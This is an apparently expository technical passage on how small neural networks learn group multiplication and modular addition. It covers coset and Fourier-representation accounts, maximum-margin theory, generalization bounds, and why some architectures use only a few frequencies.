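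In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up for S5 and S6 but reached a different conclusion. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. For example, the 24 permutations in S5 that send 1 to 5 form a coset of the subgroup that leaves 1 in place. In a typical neuron, the weights for each input take only five values, one for each coset of such a subgroup. The contributions from inputs a and b cancel if and only if the product ab lies in a particular coset, so the neuron helps determine where ab sends one of the permuted objects. The network identifies the permutation by combining many such neurons.

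Over 99.2 percent of the neurons in their 228 networks varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, most of them by a factor of more than a million. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where it is ordinary multiplication of 1 and −1. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value in the trained S5 networks, the average loss fell from 2 × 10^−6 to 4 × 10^−13, which is hard to explain on the matrix account. In the coset account, only the difference between zero and non-zero matters, and the absolute value distinguishes the two better than ReLU does.

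Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the two descriptions fit the same weights. The standard 4-dimensional representation R of S5 permutes five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. If r is one of these vectors, each entry of the list u(a) = r · R(a)s is the dot product of s with one of the five, so the list takes at most five values and is constant on cosets. It is also a linear combination of the entries of R. Conversely, they proved that any list that comes from one representation and is constant on the cosets of a non-trivial subgroup has this form.

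The two sides therefore disagreed about the algorithm but not about what the individual weights look like, and neither fully explained how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into computer-checked lower bounds on the accuracy of 100 networks trained on S5. The coset account gave a bound of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues' own account gave a bound of at least 95 percent for 45 of them, and they claim to understand only about half. Some of the rest had a higher loss despite larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a solution with a smaller normalized margin.

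The neurons these studies describe have the same form as the best neurons in the margin theorem, except that r and t also belong to a finite set that the group permutes. The theorem leaves r, s and t free, so a network with square activations can reach the maximum margin with neurons that are not constant on any cosets, for instance by taking r, s and t along arbitrary perpendicular axes. Margin maximization therefore accounts for the representations but not for the cosets, which the studies found in ReLU networks.

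Later papers disagree about whether the coset result refutes the earlier claim. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, still describe it as a refutation. Prime moduli have no useful cosets, so they define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together once they are reordered to give the neuron's wave a frequency of 1. But every single-frequency ReLU neuron is active on a set of this kind, so the definition connects the two findings without adding evidence for either. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, regard the two accounts as reconciled.

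Their experiments raise a harder problem for the margin theorem. They trained ReLU networks on 40 percent of the pairs in S5, with AdamW and weight decay. The same 4-dimensional representation dominated in all 20 runs, and it was the one earlier work had found in coset circuits. In the median run it accounted for 90 percent of the squared size of the input embeddings. In a squared network with the largest L2,3 margin, each of the two 4-dimensional representations would have 12 percent of the budget. The runs do not contradict the theorem, because the activation, the penalty and the missing pairs all differ from its assumptions, but they show how little of its prediction about S5 carries over to ordinary training.

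Jeong and colleagues do not know why the same representation always wins. Wu and colleagues had already suggested a plausible reason why it is more common: it rearranges a set of five vectors, while the smallest such set for its rival has ten. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the first representation needs 25 neurons and its rival needs 100. But the rival won all ten runs when Jeong and colleagues gave it a slightly larger share of the starting weights, 18 percent.

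The training process may also affect which representations a network learns. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), networks learn a group's features one after another, the most important first, so a network whose training stops early would have only some of them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists how representations are selected as an open problem for networks with random starting weights and ordinary weight decay.

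## Check a trained network against the theorem

Networks with squared activations, trained on the full addition table with an L2,3 penalty, match the margin theorem on every property that Morwani and colleagues measured. ReLU networks trained in more ordinary ways develop similar neurons, but such neurons don't guarantee the largest margin. For example, if both inputs share one list of weights, an idealized network of the best neurons reaches only half of γ*. The theorem doesn't cover training on a subset of the table, and the main theoretical result for that case concerns errors on unseen pairs, not the shape of the weights.

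### What to measure

The theorem fixes five properties of a trained network. The table gives the predictions for p = 71.

| Measurement | Prediction | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized L2,3 margin | γ* = 0.00046 | Centred lookup table: 17 percent of γ* |
| Largest share of a weight list's Fourier power at one frequency | 1 | Random weights: about 0.12; one-hot list: 0.03 |
| Phase mismatch, φ_u + φ_v − φ_w | 0 degrees | Random weights: any angle |
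| Each frequency's share of the summed cubed norms | 1/35 | Single-frequency network: 1 for one frequency, 0 for the rest |
| Highest wrong logit minus average wrong logit | 0 | Pure cosine with a peak of 1: 1.01 |

The normalized margin is the most informative of these because it limits the others. Suppose a network reaches 99 percent of γ*. Its margin is at most its average class-weighted margin, which is a weighted average of its neurons' scores, so that average must be at least 99 percent of the best score. A neuron with exactly 99 percent of the best score has at least 99 percent of its power at one frequency and a phase mismatch of at most 8 degrees. The same inequalities imply that, after the network is rescaled to norm 1, the highest wrong logit exceeds the average wrong logit by at most 1 percent of γ*, averaged over the table.

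At p = 71, a network with no neurons at one of the 35 frequencies can still reach 98.6 percent of γ* if the other frequencies have suitable amplitudes. A margin that seems to touch the predicted line on a plot therefore doesn't prove that every frequency is present, so it makes sense to check the frequencies separately.

The number of neurons per frequency is easier to measure than the summed cubed norms, but the theorem does not predict it. Roughly equal counts are weak evidence for margin maximization, because random assignment would also produce them. If 500 neurons were assigned at random to the 35 frequencies, each frequency would have about 14 neurons, with a standard deviation of 3.7.

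A program that treats the Fourier coefficients at k and p − k separately gives a perfect cosine a power share of one half. He et al. use a related measure, the inverse participation ratio, which divides the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients by the square of the sum of their squares. They count the sine and cosine coefficients at each frequency separately, so a perfect wave scores anywhere from 0.5 to 1 depending on its phase, and a value below 1 does not necessarily indicate a second frequency.

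### The squared network at p = 71

Morwani and colleagues trained a squared network with 500 neurons, well above the 280 that the theorem requires. They used gradient descent for 40,000 steps on the full table, with an L2,3 penalty of 10^−4. As in the S5 run, the learning rate doubled repeatedly, here from 0.05 to 51.2.

The normalized margin approached γ*. At the start, the largest power share varied widely from neuron to neuron, but by the end it was almost exactly 1 for all of them. All 35 frequencies were present, each with close to the same number of neurons.

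The theorem of Wei and colleagues concerns the limit as the penalty goes to zero, but the penalty in this run was small and nonzero. For the full addition table, the limit is unnecessary. The argument for this is short, though Morwani and colleagues do not give it.

For a given average lead, the cross-entropy on a pair is smallest when the leads over all the wrong answers are equal. The same holds across pairs, so a network with an average class-weighted margin of M has a loss of at least

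log(1 + (p − 1) · e^(−M)).

M cannot exceed γ* times the cube of the L2,3 norm. A maximum-margin network reaches that limit with all its leads equal, so it has the lowest cross-entropy of any network with the same L2,3 norm. A penalty on this norm can change the scale of the best network, or shrink it to zero if the penalty is strong enough, but it cannot change the network's shape.

If the penalty is 10^−4 times the cube of the norm, the best network at p = 71 puts the correct answer's logit only 5.5 above the others and gives that answer a probability of 78 percent. The general bound of Wei and colleagues gives no guarantee at that scale, but the network still has exactly the maximum margin.

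The global minimum is known, so the experiment tests whether gradient descent reaches it or stops somewhere worse, as it would if it started exactly at the centred lookup table. A margin close to γ* means that this run came close to the global minimum. That is good evidence for the modulus, width and penalty used, but it doesn't guarantee the same result for others.

He et al. had more trouble with squared activations. They report that training was often unstable because neurons whose phases happened to start well aligned grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output. A network dominated by a few neurons cannot reach γ*, since each frequency needs at least six neurons. One remedy they suggest is normalized gradient descent, which divides each step by the size of the gradient.

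### ReLU networks have similar neurons

Morwani and colleagues also trained a ReLU network of the same width on the same table, with an ordinary L2 penalty of 10^−4. Its neurons again covered the frequencies almost evenly, but each neuron's largest share of power at a single frequency was typically around 0.9 instead of 1. For a squared neuron, that would clearly depart from the theorem, because a neuron with 90 percent of every list's power at one frequency could have at most 89 percent of the best score. No γ* has been proven for ReLU, so we can't use the margin to determine how close this network is to optimal.

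The ReLU activation explains some of the missing power. If a neuron's input weights are perfect cosines of frequency k and the modulus is large, its average activation over all pairs with the sum c is proportional to |cos(πkc/p + φ)|, where φ is the average of the two input phases. The output weights that increase the average lead most are proportional to this wave minus its mean. Because the wave has sharp corners, 95 percent of the power in these weights is at frequency k, and the rest is at 2k, 3k and higher multiples.

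He and colleagues observed this leakage directly. They started ReLU neurons at a single frequency k, and after 30,000 steps small amounts had appeared at 3k and 5k in the input weights, and at 2k and 3k in the output weights. They prove that the pull towards the rth multiple falls off as 1/r². (Their formal statement restricts the output weights to odd multiples. Their own example, and a direct calculation, place that restriction on the input weights.)

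Their main experiment, the full-table run at p = 23 in which ReLU neurons covered all 11 frequencies, is further from the theorem's assumptions. It used AdamW with a learning rate of 10^−4 and, as He and colleagues explain in a companion article, no weight decay. Both inputs shared one list of weights, so φ_u = φ_v = φ and the phase condition becomes φ_w = 2φ. All the neurons satisfied this condition. The cosines had nearly the same amplitude across neurons. Within a frequency, the phases were spread so evenly that the averages of the sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ were all close to zero.

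He and colleagues then replaced ReLU with other activations in the trained network, without any further training.

| Activation | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (as trained) | 1.2 × 10^−8 | 100% |
| Absolute value | 0.000 | 100% |
| x² | 0.000 | 100% |
| x⁴ | 3.1 × 10^−5 | 100% |
| x⁸ | 0.051 | 100% |
| eˣ | 6.5 × 10^−4 | 100% |
| log(1 + e^(2x)) | 1.2 × 10^−3 | 100% |
| x | 4.246 | 4.1% |
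| x³ | 3.891 | 3.6% |

The last two rows are no better than guessing, which would give an accuracy of 4.3 percent and a loss of 3.14. The even spread of the phases explains the pattern. For each neuron with phase φ, there is another with a phase close to φ + 180 degrees. Its input weights have the opposite sign, but its output weights are the same, because doubling 180 degrees gives a full turn. Together, the two neurons contribute σ(x) + σ(−x) times the output weights, where σ is the activation, so any odd part of σ cancels. ReLU is ½x + ½|x|, so only ½|x| remains, while the activations x and x³ cancel completely.

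The test supports using squared activations to analyze weights that ReLU produced. It is weaker evidence about training, because the weights had already formed, and training with squares from the start was less stable.

Nor do cosine weights and matching phases show that the network maximized a margin. Without weight decay, AdamW is simply Adam, which the theorems associate with the L∞ norm. He and colleagues offer another route to the same neurons. While the logits are close to zero, the cross-entropy is approximately

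log p − (correct logit − mean of all p logits), averaged over the table.

The quantity in brackets is (p − 1)/p times the class-weighted margin. Early training on cross-entropy therefore increases the same average that the best neurons maximize, as Kunin and colleagues found for squared error. Equal logits for all the wrong answers and a margin of γ* are stronger evidence, because they also depend on how the neurons combine.

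### Shared input weights produce extra peaks

The p = 23 network shows how the neurons can pass and the network can still fail. Because its inputs share one list of weights, two unwanted waves survive and produce extra peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the one at the correct answer. He and colleagues calculate the logits for an idealized version with squared activations, equal heights, the same number of neurons at every frequency, and evenly balanced phases that satisfy φ_w = 2φ. At frequency k, the surviving waves add up to a multiple of

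cos²(πk(a − b)/p) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

so the signal is weak for pairs where k(a − b) is close to half a turn. The table shows the logits summed over all frequencies at p = 23, up to a common factor.

| Input | Correct answer | c = 2a or 2b | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 9 | 10.5 (c = 3) | 4.75 (c = 11 and c = 18) | −1 |
| 17 + 17 | 22 (c = 11) | same as the correct answer | −1 |

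For 17 + 9, the output for the correct answer is 5.75 higher than the outputs for 11 and 18, and 11.5 higher than those for the other wrong answers. When a and b are equal, the peaks at a + b, 2a and 2b coincide, and the gap rises to 23.

He and colleagues do not compare this solution with the certificate of Morwani and colleagues, but it clearly fails two of the certificate's conditions, because the wrong answers do not all tie and the lead differs from pair to pair. The certificate therefore does not apply as it stands. A proof for shared weights would have to weight the wrong answers or the pairs differently, or use different neurons.

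If we treat the shared list as two identical lists, one for each input, and give the input and output cosines equal heights, every neuron is a best neuron, so the network's average class-weighted margin is the largest possible. At p = 23, this average is 11.5 in the units of the table, while the smallest lead is 5.75. The idealized network's margin is therefore exactly half of γ*, and the ratio is the same for every odd prime.

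Replacing the squares with ReLU in the same calculation lowers the extra peaks from a half to a third of the main peak's height. Much smaller deviations also appear at other wrong answers.

None of this shows up in the accuracy or loss, because once the weights are large enough, the correct answer gets almost all of the probability despite the extra peaks. A direct check would be to replace the activation function with squaring after training and compare the resulting network's normalized L2,3 margin with γ*. If the network is close to the idealized one, the margin should be at most about half of γ*.

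Covering every frequency and the full range of phases still matters in this architecture. He et al. built networks by hand with 128 neurons and weights of a fixed size, then varied the frequencies and phases. With a single frequency the average loss was 1.64, and with all 11 it was 7 × 10^−15. Restricting the phases to a range of 72 degrees raised the loss to 4.82, even with every frequency present.

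A wider range did not always give a lower loss, which was 1 × 10^−9 at 216 degrees but 4 × 10^−7 at 288 degrees. The waves that should cancel depend on 2φ and 4φ, so phases spread evenly over half the circle already cancel them. That may be why 216 degrees did better.

### Training on part of the table

The maximum-margin theorem needs the full table, and how much this matters depends on the number of training pairs. A lookup table that stores n training pairs has 2n neurons and, at its best scale, a normalized L2,3 margin of 0.385/n. This margin grows as n shrinks, while the Fourier network's margin stays at γ*.

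Setting the two equal gives n = √2 · √p · (p − 1). At p = 71, this is about 834 pairs, or 17 percent of the addition table. With fewer training pairs and enough neurons, a lookup table that memorizes them has a larger margin than the Fourier network, so margin maximization no longer favours the Fourier solution. Above 834 pairs, the lookup table has the smaller margin, but this comparison doesn't rule out other networks that fit the training pairs with a larger margin than the Fourier network.

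Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, ask how many training pairs a network with a large margin needs to answer unseen pairs correctly. They use the squared network, with separate weights for the two inputs, but choose the L∞ norm, the size of the largest weight, because of results connecting Adam and AdamW to that norm.

Their theorem for cross-entropy training covers widths between 8p and some fixed multiple of p. It assumes that, when the largest weight is scaled to 1, the margin on the training pairs is at least proportional to p. Fourier networks meet this condition: with eight neurons per frequency and a largest weight of 1, the lead is 2p. With high probability over the choice of n training pairs, every network that meets the condition has an error rate on the whole table of at most about

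√(p^(5/3) / n), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The error therefore goes to zero if n grows faster than p^(5/3), which is a shrinking fraction of the p² pairs as p grows. At p = 71, p^(5/3) is about 1,220, or 24 percent of the pairs, but the constants are unknown, so this is a scaling law and does not give a threshold for any particular modulus.

The proof adds random noise to every weight. If no weight is large and the margin is wide, moderate noise leaves the predictions on the training pairs unchanged, so they don't depend on the exact values of the weights. This limits how much the network can have memorized. A standard PAC-Bayesian bound turns this into a guarantee for unseen pairs.

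Mohamadi and colleagues prove a stronger result for squared error. The network receives a triple (a, b, c) and must output p if c is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If it fits its training triples exactly, and its largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, then slightly more than p² of the p³ triples are enough for it to perform well on the rest. The limit on the weights is essential because networks of similar width can also fit arbitrary answers.

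By contrast, they show that early training cannot generalize in this way. A wide network with ordinary starting weights at first behaves like a kernel method, combining features fixed before training. Random starting weights favour no particular labelling of the numbers, so these features would have to suit every relabelled version of the table equally well. Unless the training set contains a constant fraction of all examples, the expected squared error stays at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. This bound does not rule out correct answers, since a network can rank the right answer first and still have a large squared error.

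In their cross-entropy experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs with an L∞ penalty of only 10^−20. The networks generalized after a delay, and the largest weight did not grow with p. The largest weight also stayed constant in the squared-error experiments, where the penalty was 10^−4. Without a penalty, a few weights did grow, but the researchers consider this unimportant for the overall behaviour.

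They conclude from their bound and the theorem of Lyu and Li that gradient descent eventually finds a solution that generalizes. This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem guarantees only a KKT point of the L2 problem, not a nearly maximal margin in either norm.

The generalization theorems also do not determine the shape of the weights. Mohamadi and colleagues use a Fourier network to prove that a suitable solution exists, but their bounds apply equally to any other network with a comparable margin or norm. One example is a network with the two-valued weights that the L∞ norm favours. Replacing each cosine in a best neuron with a square wave, which is 1 where the cosine is positive and −1 where it is negative, doubles the neuron's contribution to the average lead over the full table for large p, without changing its largest weight. In a wide enough network, such neurons can also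 make all the wrong answers tie.

Even on the full table, the network with the largest L∞ margin isn't always a network of cosines. A square wave has 81 percent of its power at its main frequency, so the power share could distinguish it from a cosine. Mohamadi and colleagues say that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution, but they do not analyze the frequencies of the weights it found.

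He et al. tracked the frequencies while training on 75 percent of the pairs at p = 23, with a weight decay of 2. By step 2,200, the network had memorized its training pairs and already had a test accuracy of about 70 percent. It got a test pair right only when the reversed pair was in the training set, because shared input weights make 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 the same calculation.

At that point, each neuron had a leading frequency and some noise at other frequencies. As training continued, the component at the leading frequency grew, weight decay removed the noise, and the test loss fell sharply. After about step 10,000, the weights began to shrink and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100 percent. Single-frequency neurons can therefore form when a quarter of the table is missing, under conditions that the margin theorem does not cover.

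## Predict how many frequencies a network will use

The margin theorem predicts that a network will use all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer do, but transformers, deeper networks and networks that learn their own input vectors use only a few. A likely reason is that ordinary weight decay penalizes the L2 norm. Spreading the computation over more frequencies doesn't increase this norm in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, but it does in networks with more layers of weights. Nobody has proved this, and some experiments suggest that the number of frequencies also depends on how training proceeds.

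### The counts

There are 56 frequencies at p = 113. The main transformer in Nanda and colleagues' paper used five of them, and McCracken and colleagues put the range across that paper's transformers at three to eight.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found similar numbers in a network without attention. A trainable embedding replaces each one-hot input with a learned vector of 128 entries. The vectors for a and b then pass through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. At the start of training, the embedding contains every frequency at roughly the same strength. After training with a strong weight decay of 0.5, only three to five remain.

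They also kept one, two or three frequencies and removed the rest. The network could not do the task with one frequency. Its loss stayed high with two and came close to zero with three. The wrong-answer gap, which is the correct answer's lead over the answer that is off by δ, explains the pattern. At p = 59, a modulus they used, one frequency of amplitude 1 gives a smallest gap of only 0.006. Two such frequencies can raise it to at most 0.34, so the network still needs large weights to separate the correct answer from the wrong answers that score closest to it.

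McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. They trained ReLU networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on 90 percent of the input pairs, for moduli from 59 to 66, with an L2 penalty of 10^−5. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer used all the frequencies. Adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduced the number to a small fraction of that.

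| Network | Modulus | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, one hidden layer, squares (Morwani and colleagues) | 71 | 35 | All |
| One-hot, one hidden layer, ReLU (Morwani and colleagues) | 71 | 35 | All |
| One-hot, one hidden layer, ReLU (He and colleagues) | 23 | 11 | All |
| One-hot, one hidden layer, sums of four numbers (Li and colleagues) | 47 | 23 | All |
| One-hot, one hidden layer, ReLU (McCracken and colleagues) | 59–66 | 29–33 | All |
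| The same with a trainable embedding or more hidden layers (McCracken and colleagues) | 59–66 | 29–33 | A small fraction |
| Trainable embedding, two hidden layers (Ding and colleagues) | 59 and others | 29 at p = 59 | 3–5 |
| One-layer transformer (Nanda and colleagues) | 113 | 56 | 3–8 |

McCracken and colleagues also measured how the smaller counts grow with the modulus. They trained transformers on moduli from 7 to 4,013 and networks without attention on moduli from 3 to 4,999, and found that a logarithmic curve fits the number of frequencies very well. At n = 4,999, 2,499 frequencies are available, so a network that follows this curve uses a tiny share of them.

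Other settings changed along with the modulus in these runs. For the networks without attention, the weight decay fell from 0.005 at the smallest modulus to 0.0000005 at the largest, the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the hidden layer always had 8n neurons. In the transformers, the embedding dimension was the smallest power of two above n. Ding and colleagues found that the number of frequencies rises with the embedding dimension even at a fixed modulus, so part of the growth in the transformers may come from their larger embeddings. The data rule out growth in proportion to n, but the logarithm only doubles between 59 and 4,999, so a slowly growing power of n could fit that range nearly as well.

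### Why a few frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues support the logarithmic law with a theorem about frequencies chosen at random. Suppose a network adds up K cosines of equal amplitude, and each frequency is drawn independently from all those available. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than g per frequency, or gK in total, provided that

K > 2 · log(n / (2 − 2ρ)) / (log(π/g) − 1),

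where the logarithms are natural. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and g = 0.1, the numerator is 9.45 and the denominator is 2.45, so K must exceed 3.86. Four random frequencies are enough.

The proof treats each wrong answer separately. Frequency k contributes 1 − cos(2πkδ/n) to the correct answer's lead over the answer that is off by δ, so the lead is small only if kδ/n is close to a whole number for all K frequencies. McCracken and colleagues replace 1 − cos x with x²/2, which turns the bad cases into a ball in K dimensions. The volume of the ball is the probability that the lead over a given wrong answer is too small. Since δ and −δ give the same lead, there are about n/2 cases, and the sum of their probabilities bounds the probability that any lead is too small. Each additional frequency shrinks the ball by a roughly constant factor, so a number of frequencies proportional to log n compensates for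 the growing number of wrong answers.

McCracken and colleagues call this argument a heuristic, and two of its steps are approximations. It treats the frequencies as continuous, although they are whole numbers. It also replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is larger, so it overstates the lead. At half a turn (x = π), the replacement gives 4.9 instead of 2.

The errors are harmless for small gaps. Counting the bad combinations for n = 113 with exact cosines and whole-number frequencies shows that four random frequencies reach a gap of 0.1 per frequency with a probability of about 90 percent or more, and three do so about 60 percent of the time. The formula is more conservative because a later step, which simplifies the volume of the ball, overstates the risk by a factor of 3.7.

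The theorem is wrong as stated for large gaps. With g = 0.9 and the same n and ρ, it requires 38 frequencies. But the average gap per frequency is only 1.01 for any choice of frequencies, and with 38 random ones the gaps vary so much between wrong answers that the chance of all of them staying above 0.9 is far below one half. The logarithmic growth still holds for any fixed g below 1, by standard bounds on sums of random variables.

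The theorem shows that a few frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin, but not that a network will use only a few. It also doesn't take the architecture into account. At n = 113, a one-hot network with one hidden layer could also reach a reasonable margin with four frequencies, yet such networks use every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that they "don't know why it occurs".

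The theorem also doesn't predict a particular number of frequencies, because its threshold depends on g and ρ, which are free choices. With g = 0.156 and ρ = 0.5, the threshold is exactly log n. That is about 4.5 for moduli of 89 and 91, which McCracken and colleagues note is close to the frequency counts in their networks.

They also propose an analogy with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits addition modulo a composite number into additions modulo its factors. A number n has at most log₂ n prime factors, so this method needs at most that many smaller additions. In their account, each frequency corresponds to a factor, even when the modulus is prime and can't be split this way. The analogy describes how a few frequencies can identify the answer, but it applies equally to networks that use every frequency.

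### What the L2 norm charges for more frequencies

Margin maximization can account for the difference if the norm changes. Morwani and colleagues prove their theorem for the L2,3 norm, but the networks that use few frequencies were trained with ordinary weight decay. They remark that their analysis could also be used to find the best neuron sizes for other exponents, but they do not pursue this, and the following calculation is not in their paper.

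Take a squared network with K frequencies, each with the eight neurons from the certificate network, and let all 8K neurons have the same norm r. The eight neurons at each frequency add up to a cosine with an amplitude proportional to r³. Let μ be the smallest wrong-answer gap per frequency when all the amplitudes are 1. The network's margin is then proportional to r³ · K · μ, and the norm determines how large r can be:

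- If the L2,3 norm is 1, then 8K · r³ = 1. The factor K cancels, and the margin is proportional to μ.
- If the L2 norm is 1, then 8K · r² = 1, so r³ is proportional to K^(−3/2). The margin is proportional to μ/√K.

Under L2,3, only the evenness of the gap matters, and using all the frequencies makes it perfectly even. Under L2, each additional frequency must raise μ enough to offset the increase in √K.

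At p = 31 there are 15 frequencies. Using all of them gives μ = 1.033, while using only frequencies 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 gives μ = 0.692, so using all 15 is better under L2,3. Under L2, using only those five is better, with 0.309 compared to 0.267 for all 15.

Four frequencies can do better than five. Frequencies 1, 4, 8 and 10 have almost the same μ, 0.683, but a higher L2 score, 0.341, because there are fewer of them. A single frequency has an L2 score of only 0.020.

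The five frequencies in the main network of Nanda and colleagues, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, also do well by this measure. If they had equal amplitudes, the wrong answer with the highest logit would be off by 16, and μ would be 0.482. In the squared network, they would reach 48 percent of the largest L2,3 margin, but under L2 they would score 0.216, compared with 0.135 for all 56 frequencies. The network is actually a transformer with unequal amplitudes, so these figures only show that its set of frequencies would be sensible under the L2 norm.

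This calculation compares only members of one family, so it does not find the network with the largest L2 margin. That network could have unequal amplitudes, neurons that mix frequencies, or fewer neurons per frequency. Using six best neurons per frequency instead of eight raises the L2 margin by 15 percent at any K, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The sets of four that Tian constructed follow a different pattern and might affect it. The calculation does prove that using every frequency equally, with best neurons, does not give the largest L2 margin at p = 31.

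### Embeddings and depth raise the degree

The same reasoning explains why ReLU networks with one hidden layer use every frequency under ordinary weight decay. A ReLU neuron has degree 2, which equals the exponent of the L2 norm, so spreading the weights over more frequencies doesn't require a larger norm, just as it doesn't for squared neurons under L2,3. The flattest gap therefore gives the largest margin. Nobody has derived the maximum margin for ReLU networks, so this isn't a full proof, but the prediction agrees with the runs in the table.

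A trainable embedding adds a layer of weights. The output then depends on the product of the embedding, the weights into the neuron and the weights out of it, so a ReLU network with one hidden layer has degree 3. A second hidden layer has the same effect. The penalty still has exponent 2.

Suppose a network of degree ν computes each frequency with separate weights, and each frequency adds a cosine of amplitude A to the logits. Multiplying the weights for one frequency by λ multiplies its amplitude by λ^ν and its share of the squared L2 norm by λ². The squared norm needed for amplitude A is therefore proportional to A^(2/ν). For degree 2, this is proportional to A, so two frequencies of amplitude A/2 need the same total squared norm as one of amplitude A. For degree 3, it is proportional to A^(2/3), so the two frequencies need 26 percent more than the one.

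*Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (2026) gives an exact version of the first case for a much simpler model. In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient of a linear predictor is a product of weights, one from each layer. With two layers, an L2 penalty on the weights is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the predictor, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With three layers, the same calculation gives a sum of the absolute values raised to the power 2/3, which favours a few large coefficients even more strongly.

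In *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers*, Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang (2026) study pruning rather than modular addition, but they find a related dependence on the degree of the activation. They show that penalizing a neuron's outgoing weights while fixing its incoming weights at norm 1 is equivalent to penalizing both jointly, and that the joint penalty takes a different form when the activation has a degree above 1.

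For K equal frequencies in a network of degree ν, the L2 margin is proportional to μ · K^(1 − ν/2). The table gives this score for some sets of frequencies at p = 31.

| Frequencies | K | Degree 2 (μ) | Degree 3 (μ/√K) | Degree 4 (μ/K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1, 4, 10 | 3 | 0.527 | 0.305 | **0.176** |
| 1, 4, 8, 10 | 4 | 0.683 | **0.341** | 0.171 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 15 | 5 | 0.692 | 0.309 | 0.138 |
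| All | 15 | **1.033** | 0.267 | 0.069 |

Of these sets, the full one is best at degree 2, the set of four at degree 3 and the set of three at degree 4. The largest change is between degrees 2 and 3, where McCracken and colleagues also saw the number of frequencies drop.

The score also leads to the logarithmic law. With too few frequencies, μ is tiny, because some wrong answer always brings all K angles to within about p^(−1/K) of a whole number of turns. This keeps μ below roughly 2π² · p^(−2/K), which is 0.004 for two frequencies at p = 4,999. The random-frequency argument shows that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough to raise μ to a fixed level such as 0.1. Adding more frequencies can then raise μ at most about tenfold, since it never exceeds p/(p − 1). For any degree ν above 2, K^(1 − ν/2) keeps falling as K grows, so the best K in this family grows like log p. For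 degree 2, the best K is always (p − 1)/2.

A trainable embedding also changes how using many neurons affects the L2 norm. All the neurons at one frequency use the same part of the embedding. Once that part is in place, the remaining weights have degree 2, so dividing the computation among more neurons doesn't increase the norm. Only a new frequency requires new weights in the embedding. Hundreds of neurons can therefore share a few frequencies under the L2 norm, as in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where 433 single-frequency neurons shared five.

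The argument is less reliable for deep networks and transformers. Neurons in a second hidden layer can combine several frequencies, so the weight norm the network needs may not be the sum of what each frequency needs separately. In transformers, softmax attention has no degree of homogeneity.

The published runs on one-hot networks don't test the argument properly either. Morwani and colleagues trained a squared network with an L2,3 norm and a ReLU network with an L2 norm, and in both cases the exponent of the norm equals the network's degree. A better test would be a one-hot squared network trained with an ordinary L2 penalty and cross-entropy loss. This network has degree 3, so if the norm argument is right, it should drop most frequencies even though it has no embedding and only one hidden layer. Squared-error runs such as those of Gromov and Tian can't test the argument, because a network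 needs every frequency to exactly fit a target of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, whatever the norm.

### The strength of weight decay

The margin determines the best network only when the penalty is very weak. With a stronger penalty the weights stay small, and the loss depends on all the wrong answers, not just the closest one. The next table shows the cross-entropy for four of the sets at p = 31 in a network of degree 3. In each row, all the networks have the same L2 norm, and the first column gives the amplitude that a single frequency would have at that norm.

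| Amplitude of a single frequency | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.74 | 1.23 | 1.36 | 2.19 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.135 |

Four frequencies are slightly better than three when the weights are larger, but three are clearly better when the weights are smaller. Stronger weight decay should therefore somewhat reduce the number of frequencies in networks of degree 3. It should make little difference in networks of degree 2, because a flat gap gives the lowest cross-entropy at any norm.

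*Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes another way weight decay could reduce the number of frequencies. It analyzes one-hot networks with one hidden layer and small starting weights. Each frequency within a neuron has three amplitudes, and at first each amplitude grows at a rate that depends on the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks all the weights. A neuron's weights fade to zero unless its fastest-growing frequency can become large within a time inversely proportional to the strength of the decay.

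The accompanying experiments used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and trained on 80 percent of the pairs, with random answers for a tenth of the training examples. The outcome depended strongly on the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Memorizes the true and random answers, with 0 percent accuracy on unseen pairs |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly all the training answers and generalizes |
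| 0.0005 | Generalizes and ignores the random answers |
| 0.001 | Fails to learn |

Most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew had nearly all their power at one frequency. The experiments support the idea of a survival threshold for neurons, but they do not show that a higher threshold leaves fewer frequencies, because the paper's main results do not include a frequency count for each strength.

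A threshold for individual neurons would not by itself explain why a network uses five frequencies. In this analysis, each neuron's winning frequency depends on its own random starting weights. If 433 surviving neurons each settled independently on one of 56 frequencies, the expected number of unused frequencies would be only 0.02. For the network to end up with five, either almost all the neurons must die or they must affect which frequencies the others learn.

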